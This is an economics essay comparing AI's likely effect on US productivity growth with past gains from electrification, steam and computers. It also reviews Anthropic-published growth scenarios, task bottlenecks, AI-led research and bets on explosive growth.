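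Adoption also depends on people changing how they work. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, cites a survey in which only 36 percent of workers felt properly trained to use AI. Managers may resist changes that shrink their departments, and staff have little reason to show how quickly AI can do their jobs. Levanon, in *Economic Outlook*, observes that many firms have started redesigning their work around AI but few have finished. He expects the gap between what AI makes possible and what firms do with it to produce years of catch-up growth. A large gap leaves room for that growth, but it could also persist, because better models don't by themselves make a company quicker to retrain its staff or change who approves what.

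## Electrification, computers and the timing of past gains

American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s. Computers had a similar effect about 25 years after the first microprocessor appeared in 1971. On either timetable, AI would add most to growth well after 2030. Both technologies eventually raised productivity a great deal, though the gains from computers lasted only about eight years.

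### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still supplied well under half a percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing, according to economic historian Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

Most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day even if most of the machines were idle, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, often out of the order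 in which the work passed through them.

The first factories to use electricity kept this layout. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which drove 1,200 looms in one Connecticut textile mill. In the 1890s some new factories had a separate motor and short shaft for each group of machines, so one department could work late without turning every shaft in the building. Finally, manufacturers put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts, an arrangement engineers called unit drive.

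With unit drive, a factory could arrange its machines in the order of production, so that materials travelled less. Removing the belts and pulleys made room for overhead cranes and better lighting. Workers could control the speed of their machines more precisely, and owners could extend a building without rehanging shafts. Manufacturers who had switched to electric drive often reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers, according to a 1901 summary by F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University.

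The direct saving on fuel was tiny by comparison. Devine finds that driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was at best about 0.75 percent of costs (0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075). Economists use the same multiplication to estimate AI's effect on productivity. In 1900 it would have left out nearly all of the gain, which came from redesigning the factory. Estimates based on time saved on today's tasks could be too low for the same reason. But Crocker's figures probably exaggerate the difference, since manufacturers had more reason to report successes than failures.

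### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

The table shows how slowly electric motors spread and how suddenly productivity then rose. The growth rates come from Devine's figures for manufacturing:

| Period | Electric share of factory power at the end (percent) | Output (percent a year) | Hours worked (percent a year) | Capital (percent a year) | Output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
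| 1899–1909 | 25 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 1909–19 | 53 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 1919–29 | 78 | 5.1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

Electric motors went from less than 5 percent of factory power to more than half in twenty years, but productivity growth did not improve during that time. One reason is that many of the motors still turned the shafts that steam engines had driven. Few owners would scrap a working steam engine and its shafts early, so unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, spread mainly through new buildings. Machines also had to be adapted to take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done this for only 30 percent of their products.

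Factories also needed cheap power. In 1909 they generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent, which made unit drive available to small firms that couldn't afford a power plant. Experts still disagreed about whether unit drive was worthwhile. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

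In the 1920s manufacturers produced much more with fewer hours of work and hardly any more capital, so almost all of the growth in output came from TFP. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, by David and Wright, identifies manufacturing as the main driver of the rise in TFP growth across the private economy. The 1999 conference version of their paper, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, reports that TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for more than 25 years, then by 6 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

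Electricity probably doesn't explain all of the surge. David found that it was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive, but factories were also adopting assembly lines at the time. Part of the gain also came from accounting. Devine notes that as factories closed their own power plants, the labour and capital used to run them moved to the utilities, which made manufacturing look more efficient.

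The whole economy grew quickly in the 1920s, but it had also grown quickly before the gains from electrification arrived. Devine's figures for gross national product, which is close to GDP, show growth of 4.8 percent a year from 1900 to 1910, mostly from adding workers and machines. Growth averaged 2.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1930, but that includes a fall of about 8.5 percent in 1930, according to BEA data, as the Depression began. Up to 1929, growth averaged a little over 4 percent a year.

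Steam raised productivity more slowly than electricity did, and by less. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam added less than 0.01 percentage point a year to British productivity growth from 1760 to 1800, according to *The silent wager* (Bales 2026), a paper from the German development bank KfW. High-pressure engines raised steam's contribution to between 0.2 and 0.3 point a year from 1830 to 1850. Devine suggests one reason electricity had a larger effect. American factories that changed from water to steam power kept the same shafts and much the same layout, so they gained little beyond cheaper and more reliable power.

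### Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Labour productivity in private business had grown by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972. From 1988 to 1996 it grew by 0.8 percent a year, on the data David used. Later revisions, which included counting software as investment, raised estimated growth for the early 1990s, but it was still well below that of the 1960s.

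Computers were also a smaller part of the economy than they seemed. Oliner and Sichel (2000), two Federal Reserve economists, estimate in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year from 1991 to 1995. But hardware accounted for only 1.4 percent of business income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to growth (0.17 × 1.4 = 0.24). They conclude that there had never been much of a puzzle, because expectations had been unrealistic.

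David thought firms were using computers much as early factory owners had used electric motors. Many companies bought personal computers but kept their mainframes, and some staff used the PCs as little more than mainframe terminals. General-purpose software let people produce better-looking reports and slides, but it rarely changed how a department worked. Firms had mostly started with whatever was easiest to introduce, and much current use of AI looks similar.

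### The speed-up of the late 1990s

Productivity growth picked up at the end of 1995. Oliner and Sichel split it into the contributions of information technology (IT), which includes computers, software and communications equipment, and everything else:

| Percentage points a year, nonfarm business | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in IT | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| More efficient production of computers and their chips | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
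| Other capital deepening | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Labour quality | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Other TFP growth | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.66 |

Investment and production together account for 0.72 point of the 1.05-point speed-up, or about two thirds. Both depended on falling prices. As computers became cheaper, firms bought far more of them, and hardware investment more than quadrupled in real terms after 1995. Computers also had to earn a lot for each dollar spent on them, for the same reasons AI servers do today. Oliner and Sichel estimate that a personal computer in 1997 had to bring in 68 percent of its price each year, with 64 points of that just offsetting its loss of value.

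Computer and chip makers produced only about 2 percent of business output, but TFP in chip production grew by around 45 percent a year, fast enough to affect the national figures. The US may get less of this kind of growth from AI because it imports most of the chips and many of the servers.

Any gain that firms got from using computers, beyond the return needed to cover the machines' cost, is part of "other TFP growth". That row also includes everything unrelated to computers. The internet had contributed little to it by 1999. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales that year and assumed that selling online saved 10 percent of the cost. The saving came to about 0.2 percent of business output, which added well under 0.1 percentage point a year to growth.

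Oliner and Sichel put the contribution of computer hardware alone at about 0.6 percentage point, but they cited other estimates of 0.4 and 0.8. They also cited an estimate of −0.3 for 1985 to 1998, which assumes that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work. They found that estimate implausible because it implies that the cost of training and technical support would mostly disappear once firms stopped buying so many computers.

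Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made the best-known case against a computer revolution. In 1999 he argued that the production of computers accounted for the entire rise in trend productivity growth, and that most of the remaining speed-up was a temporary effect of the economic boom. On this view, businesses that only used computers had gained nothing unusual from them. After BEA revised its data, Gordon estimated that trend growth had risen by 0.5 point and that computer production accounted for 0.3 of that, which left at most 0.2 point for gains from using computers.

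### The gains from using computers, and their end

The largest gains from use came just after Gordon wrote. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, gives TFP growth for industries that make IT, industries that use it heavily, and the rest of private business. Multiplying each group's growth by its average share of output gives its approximate contribution:

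| Percentage points a year | Before 1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–04 | 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that make IT | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Industries that use IT heavily | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Other industries | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| TFP growth in private business | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

IT producers led the first part of the boom, and industries that used IT led the second. TFP in wholesale trade, for example, grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 as firms used computers to reorganise their inventories and supply chains. In manufacturing, makers of industrial valves switched from large runs of standard products to customised ones, which required new skills and different management.

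Standard growth accounting has trouble explaining why users gained so much TFP. If a firm buys more computers because they are cheap, the benefit should appear as capital deepening. Basu and Fernald's *Information and Communications Technology as a General-Purpose Technology* (2008) suggests that cheap computers led firms to use their staff and other equipment very differently, much as unit drive had led factories to do.

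The timing also fits the J-curve. IT capital grew by 16 percent a year in the late 1990s but by only 8 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, so firms were probably shifting effort from installing new systems to ordinary production. Fernald cites a later study by Oliner, Sichel and a colleague that attributes about 0.5 points of a 0.8-point rise in TFP growth after 2000 to this shift. If so, much of the measured surge was a delayed return on earlier work, and firms were doing less of the work that would produce later gains.

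Productivity growth fell back around the end of 2003, four years before the Great Recession, so the recession can't have caused it. Fernald also tests whether the housing boom was responsible. TFP growth outside construction, property, finance and natural resources slowed even more than in business as a whole. Labour productivity in wholesale trade slowed in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and differences in house prices explained little of the slowdown across states.

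Growth may also have continued without showing up in the statistics, because many new online services were free. Fernald cites an estimate that free internet services were worth about $300 billion a year to their users, or 2 percent of GDP. Even if all of that value had appeared within ten years, it would have added only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

The simplest explanation is that firms had already made the most valuable changes. A wholesaler that has computerised its warehouses keeps the benefit but can't computerise them again. Fernald concluded that growth had returned to normal and expected GDP to grow about 2.1 percent a year in the long run. CBO gives the same figure for potential growth from 2026 to 2030.

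### How much of the late-1990s boom came from hours

According to Oliner and Sichel, business output grew by 4.9 percent a year from 1996 to 1999, while output per hour grew by 2.7 percent. An increase in total hours worked accounted for the other 2.2 percentage points, which was nearly half of the growth and more than IT contributed through investment and production combined.

Some of those hours came from people leaving unemployment, but the labour force was also growing much faster than it is now. If hours had grown by only 0.3 percent a year, the upper end of what seems likely for 2027 to 2030, the same productivity growth would have raised business output by 3.0 percent a year. Productivity might have grown slightly faster in that case, because firms would have had more equipment for each worker. GDP would probably have grown by 2.5 to 3 percent a year.

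In the years after 2000, TFP grew faster than in the late 1990s, but Fernald finds that labour and capital together grew by only a quarter to half a percent a year, compared with more than 2 percent before. GDP growth didn't reach 4 percent in any year from 2001 to 2004, even though businesses were getting more out of computers than ever.

### The three episodes compared

The next table gives each technology's boost to annual productivity growth at its peak. The electricity figure assumes that manufacturing was a quarter of the economy. TFP growth in manufacturing rose by about 5 points, which would have added 1.3 points nationally, or less if other changes caused part of the rise. For computers, the lower figure is Oliner and Sichel's 0.7 point for 1996 to 1999. The higher figure is the full 1.4-point rise in business TFP growth between the years before 1995 and 2000–04, multiplied by business's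 three-quarters share of GDP.

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computers (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Watt's patent, 1769 | First use in factories, 1883 | Microprocessor, 1971 |
| Period of peak effect | 1830–50 | 1919–29 | 1996–2003 |
| Years from start to peak | 61–81 | 36–46 | 25–32 |
| Boost to yearly productivity growth (percentage points) | 0.2–0.3 | Up to 1.3 | 0.7–1.0 |
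| How long the peak lasted | About 20 years | About 10 years | About 8 years |
| GDP growth at the time (percent a year) | – | Just over 4 | 4.5 in 1997–2000, then below 4 |

For the economy to grow 4 percent a year, AI would have to add about 1.2 points a year to TFP growth. That isn't obviously too much for a technology of this kind, since electricity may have added that much and computers came fairly close. But 1.2 points would be enough only if investment rose in step with efficiency, which didn't happen with electricity or computers. Capital in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year in the 1920s, and IT investment slowed sharply after 2000. AI would also have to reach its peak effect within about eight years of ChatGPT's release.

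### Whether AI will keep to the old timetable

Economists who expect AI to move faster, including Erik Brynjolfsson, argue that much of the groundwork is already in place. Bales suggests that AI may work more like a final addition to a fully digital economy than a new foundation, which could make the gains arrive abruptly. Messer, whose company sells AI to businesses, says that even customers that start with the wrong people or the wrong approach fix their mistakes in weeks. His commercial interest makes this weak evidence, but a factory owner who had built around a line shaft could not have fixed a mistake that quickly.

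Falling costs also suggest that AI will spread faster than electricity and computers did, though this evidence may be weaker than it looks. The price of electricity fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade, and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. David cites an estimate that the price of computer services fell by about 8 percent a year around 1990. The cost of AI chip performance is falling by 31 percent a year. If price determined how fast a technology spreads, AI would spread several times faster than either of the others did. David argues that the speed depends more on how easily firms can change everything else about the way they work, and cheaper chips help only a little with that.

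There is also a mathematical reason to expect a delay. David shows that a cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth only after it has spread more than halfway. If each user cuts costs by the same fraction,

TFP growth = saving × yearly rise in the share of users ÷ (1 − saving × share of users)

When a technology spreads along an S-curve, the share of users rises fastest at the halfway point. Productivity growth peaks slightly later, because average costs have already fallen and each further switch cuts them by a larger percentage. If switching cuts a user's costs by 30 percent, growth peaks when 54 percent have switched. Electric motors began to supply more than half of factory power in about 1918, just before the surge in productivity.

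Arnon estimates that AI is already used for about a fifth of the work it could eventually help with. Electric motors were at that stage in about 1907 and took another 11 years to reach half. If the trend in worker surveys continues, AI would reach half in four years, by about 2030. Even at that speed, AI's largest contribution to growth would come around 2030 or later.

The halfway rule isn't reliable enough to settle the matter. By David's measure, computers provided a little under 38 percent of the services of business equipment in 1997, yet productivity had already been growing faster for over a year. The rule also assumes that every user saves the same amount. If AI agents keep improving, the saving per user will rise along with the number of users, and growth could speed up well before the halfway point.

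Predicting the date from past delays is even less reliable. The three lags in the table have midpoints of about 71, 41 and 28 years, so each is roughly three fifths to two thirds as long as the one before. Continuing the pattern gives a lag of 16 to 19 years for AI. That puts the peak in about 2040 if the count starts with ChatGPT in late 2022, or about 2030 if it starts in 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in recognising images. The history gives no basis for choosing between these starting points. The choice is just as arbitrary for computers, which businesses had used for years before the microprocessor.

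Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and economists study steam, electricity and computers because these technologies turned out to matter a great deal. An inventor's or investor's list of promising technologies from 1900 or 1970 would include many that never affected national productivity, so the successful cases are weak evidence about the chance that AI will join them. David himself warned against basing forecasts on the close resemblance between computers and electric motors. He found that two measures of their spread had grown at almost the same rate, about 26 percent a year, and thought this was more likely than not a coincidence.

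Economists also misread the computer boom while it was happening. In 1999, shortly before the largest gains began, Gordon saw almost no gain from using computers. In February 2000, Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizable part of the boost from IT would last for several years. It did, but it was over by the end of 2003.

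## Full automation, AI-led research and the tasks that slow growth

At their peak, electricity and computers each raised US productivity growth by about 1 percentage point a year. Many people in the AI industry expect far more from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said it could push economic growth to 10–15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade (Moll and Imas, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026). The usual argument is that AI will replace workers instead of just helping them, and will take over much of the research that makes the economy more efficient. Only a small part of this would have to come true for growth to reach 4 percent.

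### If machines could do all the work

Capital normally runs into diminishing returns. If a country adds 10 percent to its machines and buildings but has no more workers, output rises by only about 4 percent, assuming that capital earns 40 percent of income. If the machines could run themselves, 10 percent more capital would bring 10 percent more output, and part of that could pay for still more machines. Growth would then depend on three numbers:

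growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation rate

With today's rates of investment, depreciation and output per dollar of capital, even full automation wouldn't speed up growth. Korinek and colleagues assume that the US has about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly GDP and that 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. Investing a quarter of GDP would then give growth of about 2 percent a year (0.25 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05 = 0.021), about the same as now. For explosive growth, capital would have to produce far more per dollar, or the country would have to invest far more of its output.

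People who expect an explosion think capital would produce far more. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from government tables of what each industry buys from the others. The calculation is an estimate of how fast factories, mines and power plants could copy themselves if they needed no workers, using only today's techniques. Much of the country's capital today is houses, shops and offices, which don't produce machines, so an economy that concentrated on making more capital would get much more out of each dollar of it.

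That is an upper limit, and it applies only after robots can do all physical work. The industries that make capital goods are also a small part of the economy, so expanding them would take years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, concluded that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. But Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Someone can therefore expect explosive growth, but not this decade.

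Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that a country that doubles its workers, machines and stock of ideas more than doubles its output, because everyone can use a new idea at once. For the past century or so, the population has grown too slowly for this to have much effect. AI workers could multiply as fast as companies can build chips, and many of them could do research.

Economic theory can't settle how AI will affect growth. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek survey standard growth models and find possible effects ranging from slower growth to infinite output in a finite time. The result depends on what AI can do and how quickly people adopt it, so a model with explicit numbers for both is more useful for estimating growth through 2030.

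### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' model, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, produces such numbers without requiring full automation. Its sponsor sells AI, but the scenarios are not forecasts, and the economists assign them no probabilities.

In the model, the economy produces output by combining many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house. Either a worker or a machine performs each one, whichever is cheaper. AI can affect only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Five inputs describe it:

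| AI input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (percent of all tasks) | 14 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| How often people use it for those tasks (percent) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Cost saving per task (percent) | 26–36 | 26 | 36 | 55 |
| AI use that replaces the worker (percent) | As in 2030 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New tasks for people per task automated | As in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

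Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all tasks done with AI. It starts at 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent by 2030. The starting share is much lower than the 8 percent of work that surveys suggest, because the economists give half weight to AI use that only assists a worker and leave out tasks for which people rarely use AI.

The next table gives the results for January 2030, when the model stops. Korinek and colleagues report an exact growth rate only for the final year, so the rates for 2027 and 2028 are estimates from their equations.

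| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth during 2027 (percent) | 2.2 | 3.2 | About 6 |
| GDP growth during 2028 (percent) | 2.3 | 4.1 | About 10 |
| GDP growth during 2029 (percent) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| GDP above the no-AI path (percent) | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path (percent) | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| Unemployment rate (percent) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

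The no-AI path is the course that output would have taken without AI, which in this model means growth of 2 percent a year.

In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by about 15 percent from mid-2026 to January 2030, or 4.1 percent a year, and growth is well above that rate by the end. However, a third of a point of that annual rate comes from growth in the labour force, and the Federal Reserve estimates that the potential labour force has almost stopped growing. Without labour force growth, the average is 3.8 percent.

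In the extreme scenario, AI fully automates 27 percent of tasks and growth reaches 15 percent. In Epoch AI's quite different model, growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, according to *AI and explosive growth redux*. In both models, automating about a third of the economy's work in a few years would produce growth far above anything in US history. That seems right, but nobody has observed automation at close to that speed.

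### What the substantial scenario assumes

For the share of tasks done with AI to reach 12 percent by 2030, it would have to rise almost ninefold in three and a half years, or by about 85 percent a year. In worker surveys, the share of hours spent with generative AI grew by about a third a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. That rate would be too slow, though the surveys measure hours rather than tasks, and AI that works by itself could spread faster than chatbots have.

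Three quarters of AI use also has to replace workers outright, which matters more than the saving per task. In the model's first-order equations, cheaper tasks raise output per worker by 5.4 percent in the substantial scenario, including the investment that cheaper production encourages. Moving work from people to machines adds another 6.8 percent. When a machine takes over a clerk's work at the same cost, output rises without any gain in efficiency, because the country has the machine's output as well as whatever the clerk does next. Higher capital costs and bottlenecks then reduce the total by about 3.5 percentage points.

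This works only if displaced workers like the clerk find other jobs. In the substantial scenario, employment falls by 3.9 percent in cognitive occupations and grows by 4.6 percent in others. Korinek and colleagues assume that displaced workers find it about half as easy as usual to switch, yet unemployment rises by less than a percentage point. If wages in cognitive jobs fell more slowly, firms would lay off more people, but the GDP gain would still be 7.7 percent.

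The country would also need the extra machines. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts GDP in the substantial scenario at $36.3 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices. The no-AI path has $3.50 of capital per dollar of GDP, so a capital stock 13.8 percent larger than on that path means about $16 trillion of extra capital. Little of it would have been in place by mid-2026, so businesses would have to add roughly $4 trillion a year on top of normal investment, about five times what the six largest US cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. Falling chip prices would narrow this gap, but it is very large.

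Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds strongly to higher returns. For each 1 percent increase in what capital can be rented for, the capital stock grows by 3 percent, a response economists call the elasticity of supply. They took the figure from research on household saving by Ben Moll and two co-authors and halved it. They acknowledge that it is still more than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, and defend it on the grounds that companies can build data centres in a year or two and borrow worldwide. They also test other values:

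| Elasticity of capital supply | Extra capital, substantial scenario (percent) | GDP gain, substantial scenario (percent) | GDP gain, extreme scenario (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| 6 | 15.7 | 9.1 | 37.2 |
| Unlimited | 18.2 | 10.0 | 43.3 |

With an elasticity of 1, growth in the substantial scenario averages about 3.6 percent from mid-2026 to January 2030, or 3.3 percent if the labour force doesn't grow. The average wage ends up 1.6 percent below its no-AI path, because workers have lost tasks to machines and capital is too scarce to make their remaining work much more productive. Even this version needs about $11 trillion of extra capital.

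The model leaves out recessions, shortages of demand and robots. Leaving out robots could make its scenarios too cautious, though probably not by much before 2030. Some reviewers told Anthropic that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

### Why some tasks hold back the rest

AI can become extremely good at some tasks without making the economy much richer, because people still need the others. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so if a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, people want only about 5 percent more of it. With that value, their production function simplifies to

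output = 1 ÷ (sum over all tasks of weight² ÷ amount done)

The weight is the task's share of spending before AI. Suppose the economy has two halves, each with a weight of 0.5, and workers do 0.5 units of each. If we leave out capital for simplicity, output is 1 ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.5 + 0.25 ÷ 0.5) = 1.

Now suppose AI makes the first half of the tasks free, so people can have unlimited amounts of them. That half drops out of the sum. If its former workers do nothing else, output is 1 ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.5) = 2. If they all move to the other half, they double the amount done there and output is 1 ÷ (0.25 ÷ 1) = 4. The country would therefore be only two to four times as rich as before.

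The result depends heavily on the elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, output in the example would have no limit, and with an elasticity close to zero it could at most double. Korinek and colleagues take their estimate from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and other studies have found values above one. They also apply it within a single task, so they treat a contract reviewed by AI as a poor substitute for one reviewed by a person. This makes bottlenecks worse than they would be if customers couldn't tell the difference.

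Bottlenecks are a much better argument against 15 percent growth than against 4 percent. If output quadrupled over four years, it would still grow 41 percent a year. In the same example, making only 4 to 7 percent of tasks free would raise output by 8 percent, about the gain that 4 percent growth requires over four years. If equipment were scarce, a somewhat larger share of tasks would have to become free. In the substantial scenario, bottlenecks reduce the TFP gain only from 3.2 to 2.9 percent. They slow growth much more once AI has already made a large part of the economy cheap.

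Economists call the tasks that limit output weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use them to explain why automation hasn't already caused explosive growth. They attribute most past TFP growth to better machines. In their slides of the same title (2026), they state their main assumption, that firms have on average automated the tasks with the highest labour costs first. If so, past automation removed some of the worst bottlenecks, and the next tasks may bring smaller gains.

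Computers are the clearest example. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. US growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers spread. The essay still argues that AI could quite possibly speed up growth, because it could eventually automate the thinking that computers left to people.

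Spending also shifts towards tasks that machines haven't made cheaper. If AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 90 percent, that half would fall from 50 to 24 percent of spending, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Cutting their cost by another 10 percent would then raise output by about 2.4 percent, compared with 5 percent when they were half of spending. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* describes the same pattern in farming and manufacturing, whose shares of GDP have shrunk as they became more productive. Growth then depends increasingly on work that is "essential and yet hard to improve", which today probably includes much of health care and construction.

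Firms can overcome a bottleneck by automating the task that causes it, and high wages give them a reason to try. In the extreme scenario, pay for non-cognitive work is 34 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. Such a raise for electricians would give robotics companies more reason to automate their work, but designing, testing and manufacturing the robots would take most of the decade.

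### Why AI-led research adds so little by 2030

An AI system that did the work of thousands of scientists would add little to growth in Korinek and colleagues' model. The stock of ideas determines how productive workers are at tasks AI doesn't affect. In January 2030, it is only 0.6 percent above its no-AI path even in the extreme scenario, and 0.2 percent above it in the substantial scenario.

The model uses this equation:

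growth of ideas = constant × research input ÷ (stock of ideas)^2.86

The power of 2.86 means ideas get harder to find. When the stock of ideas is 1 percent larger, it takes 2.86 percent more research to keep it growing at the same rate. Research input is a fixed share of GDP in any given year, so AI increases it only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research spending are both 32 percent higher by 2030, but that raises the growth of ideas only from 1.7 to about 2 percent a year. Most of the increase comes in the last two years, so it has little time to accumulate.

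The result would be very different if AI raised research input directly. If AI doubled effective research in every field at the start of 2027, then by the same equation the stock of ideas would be nearly 6 percent above its no-AI path four years later. Output per worker would rise by the same amount once capital caught up. That would provide most of the extra growth needed to reach 4 percent.

That is too optimistic for most fields. A biologist with an excellent AI assistant still has to wait for cells to grow and patients to finish trials, and a company needs time to turn a discovery into a product. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before covers only one company's AI research, where many experiments can run entirely on computers.

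But AI research could have a large effect by improving AI itself. The model counts that improvement in its inputs for AI's capability, not in the stock of ideas. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI to improve itself in this way. In that scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and saves 55 percent on each. If AI that capable were adopted as slowly as in the modest scenario, with the substantial scenario's assumptions about displaced workers, the model's equations would give a GDP gain of about 9 percent, before subtracting losses from higher unemployment. Fairly good AI used twice as often would raise GDP by about as much.

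Some models have much stronger feedback because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. By the equation above, growth can speed up without outside help only if a 1 percent gain in ideas raises research input by more than 2.86 percent. When people do the research, a 1 percent gain raises GDP and the research budget by only about 1 percent, which is far too little. A better algorithm could let the same chips run more AI researchers, make each one more capable, and help pay for more chips. Together, these effects might raise research input enough to pass the threshold.

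Korinek also helped build a model, with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden, in which automated research makes growth explode. The two groups of models make different assumptions about how much research AI can automate and how much an advance in one field helps the others. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes that models of an intelligence explosion also generally assume that ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues describe their estimate as probably a lower bound, and more than one reviewer told Anthropic that it was too low.

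The weak research effect seems a reasonable assumption for growth in most of the economy before 2030. The forecast for AI itself is more likely to be wrong. If AI companies automate their own research soon, AI tools in 2029 could be much better than those in the substantial scenario.

### What double-digit growth would need

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think that growth of 10 percent or more is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, though they describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and expect its abilities to keep growing rapidly. They show that a slightly modified textbook growth model can produce explosive growth from ordinary-looking numbers, but they object that such models rely on five conditions that would all have to hold at once.

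Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is a useful check on that list, because it does reach double-digit growth:

| Condition given by Moll and Imas | In the extreme scenario |
|---|---|
| Fast automation across the whole economy | Partly needed: AI does 30 percent of tasks, but no physical work |
| Continued high spending on what machines produce | Partly needed: spending shifts to other work, but gradually |
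| Buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest | Needed: the capital stock is 56 percent larger |
| No AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value | Assumed: the model leaves them out |
| Explosive technological growth from AI-led research | Not needed outside AI: other ideas add 0.6 percent |

So double-digit growth may not need all five conditions in full, at least for a year or two. Binder and *The AI Industrial Explosion* describe economies that double every year or so even with no better technology than today's. But to grow that fast without rapid technical progress, these economies have to automate nearly all physical work as well.

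The condition about buyers and investors may be the hardest to meet quickly. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. They would have to spend or reinvest it, and a company will build another factory only if it expects customers. Moll and Imas also mention jobs too messy to automate, scarce physical inputs, and services that people want from another person. A patient might accept a diagnosis from AI but still want a human nurse, and spending on nurses would limit how much growth could rise.

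Erdil and Besiroglu considered many of the same problems in 2023, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They concluded that none of the nine objections they examined decisively ruled out explosive growth. That is compatible with most of what Moll and Imas argue, because an obstacle can make explosive growth unlikely by a particular date without making it impossible.

Moll has bet on this view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and a partner lose $240,000 if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year at any time before 2034. Otherwise they win $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At these stakes, each side would expect to break even if the chance of such growth were 20 percent. By November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was also on MacAskill's side, according to EconoTimes'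 *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Growth of 4 percent would leave MacAskill's side far short of winning, so the bet is of little help in judging whether the US will reach that rate.

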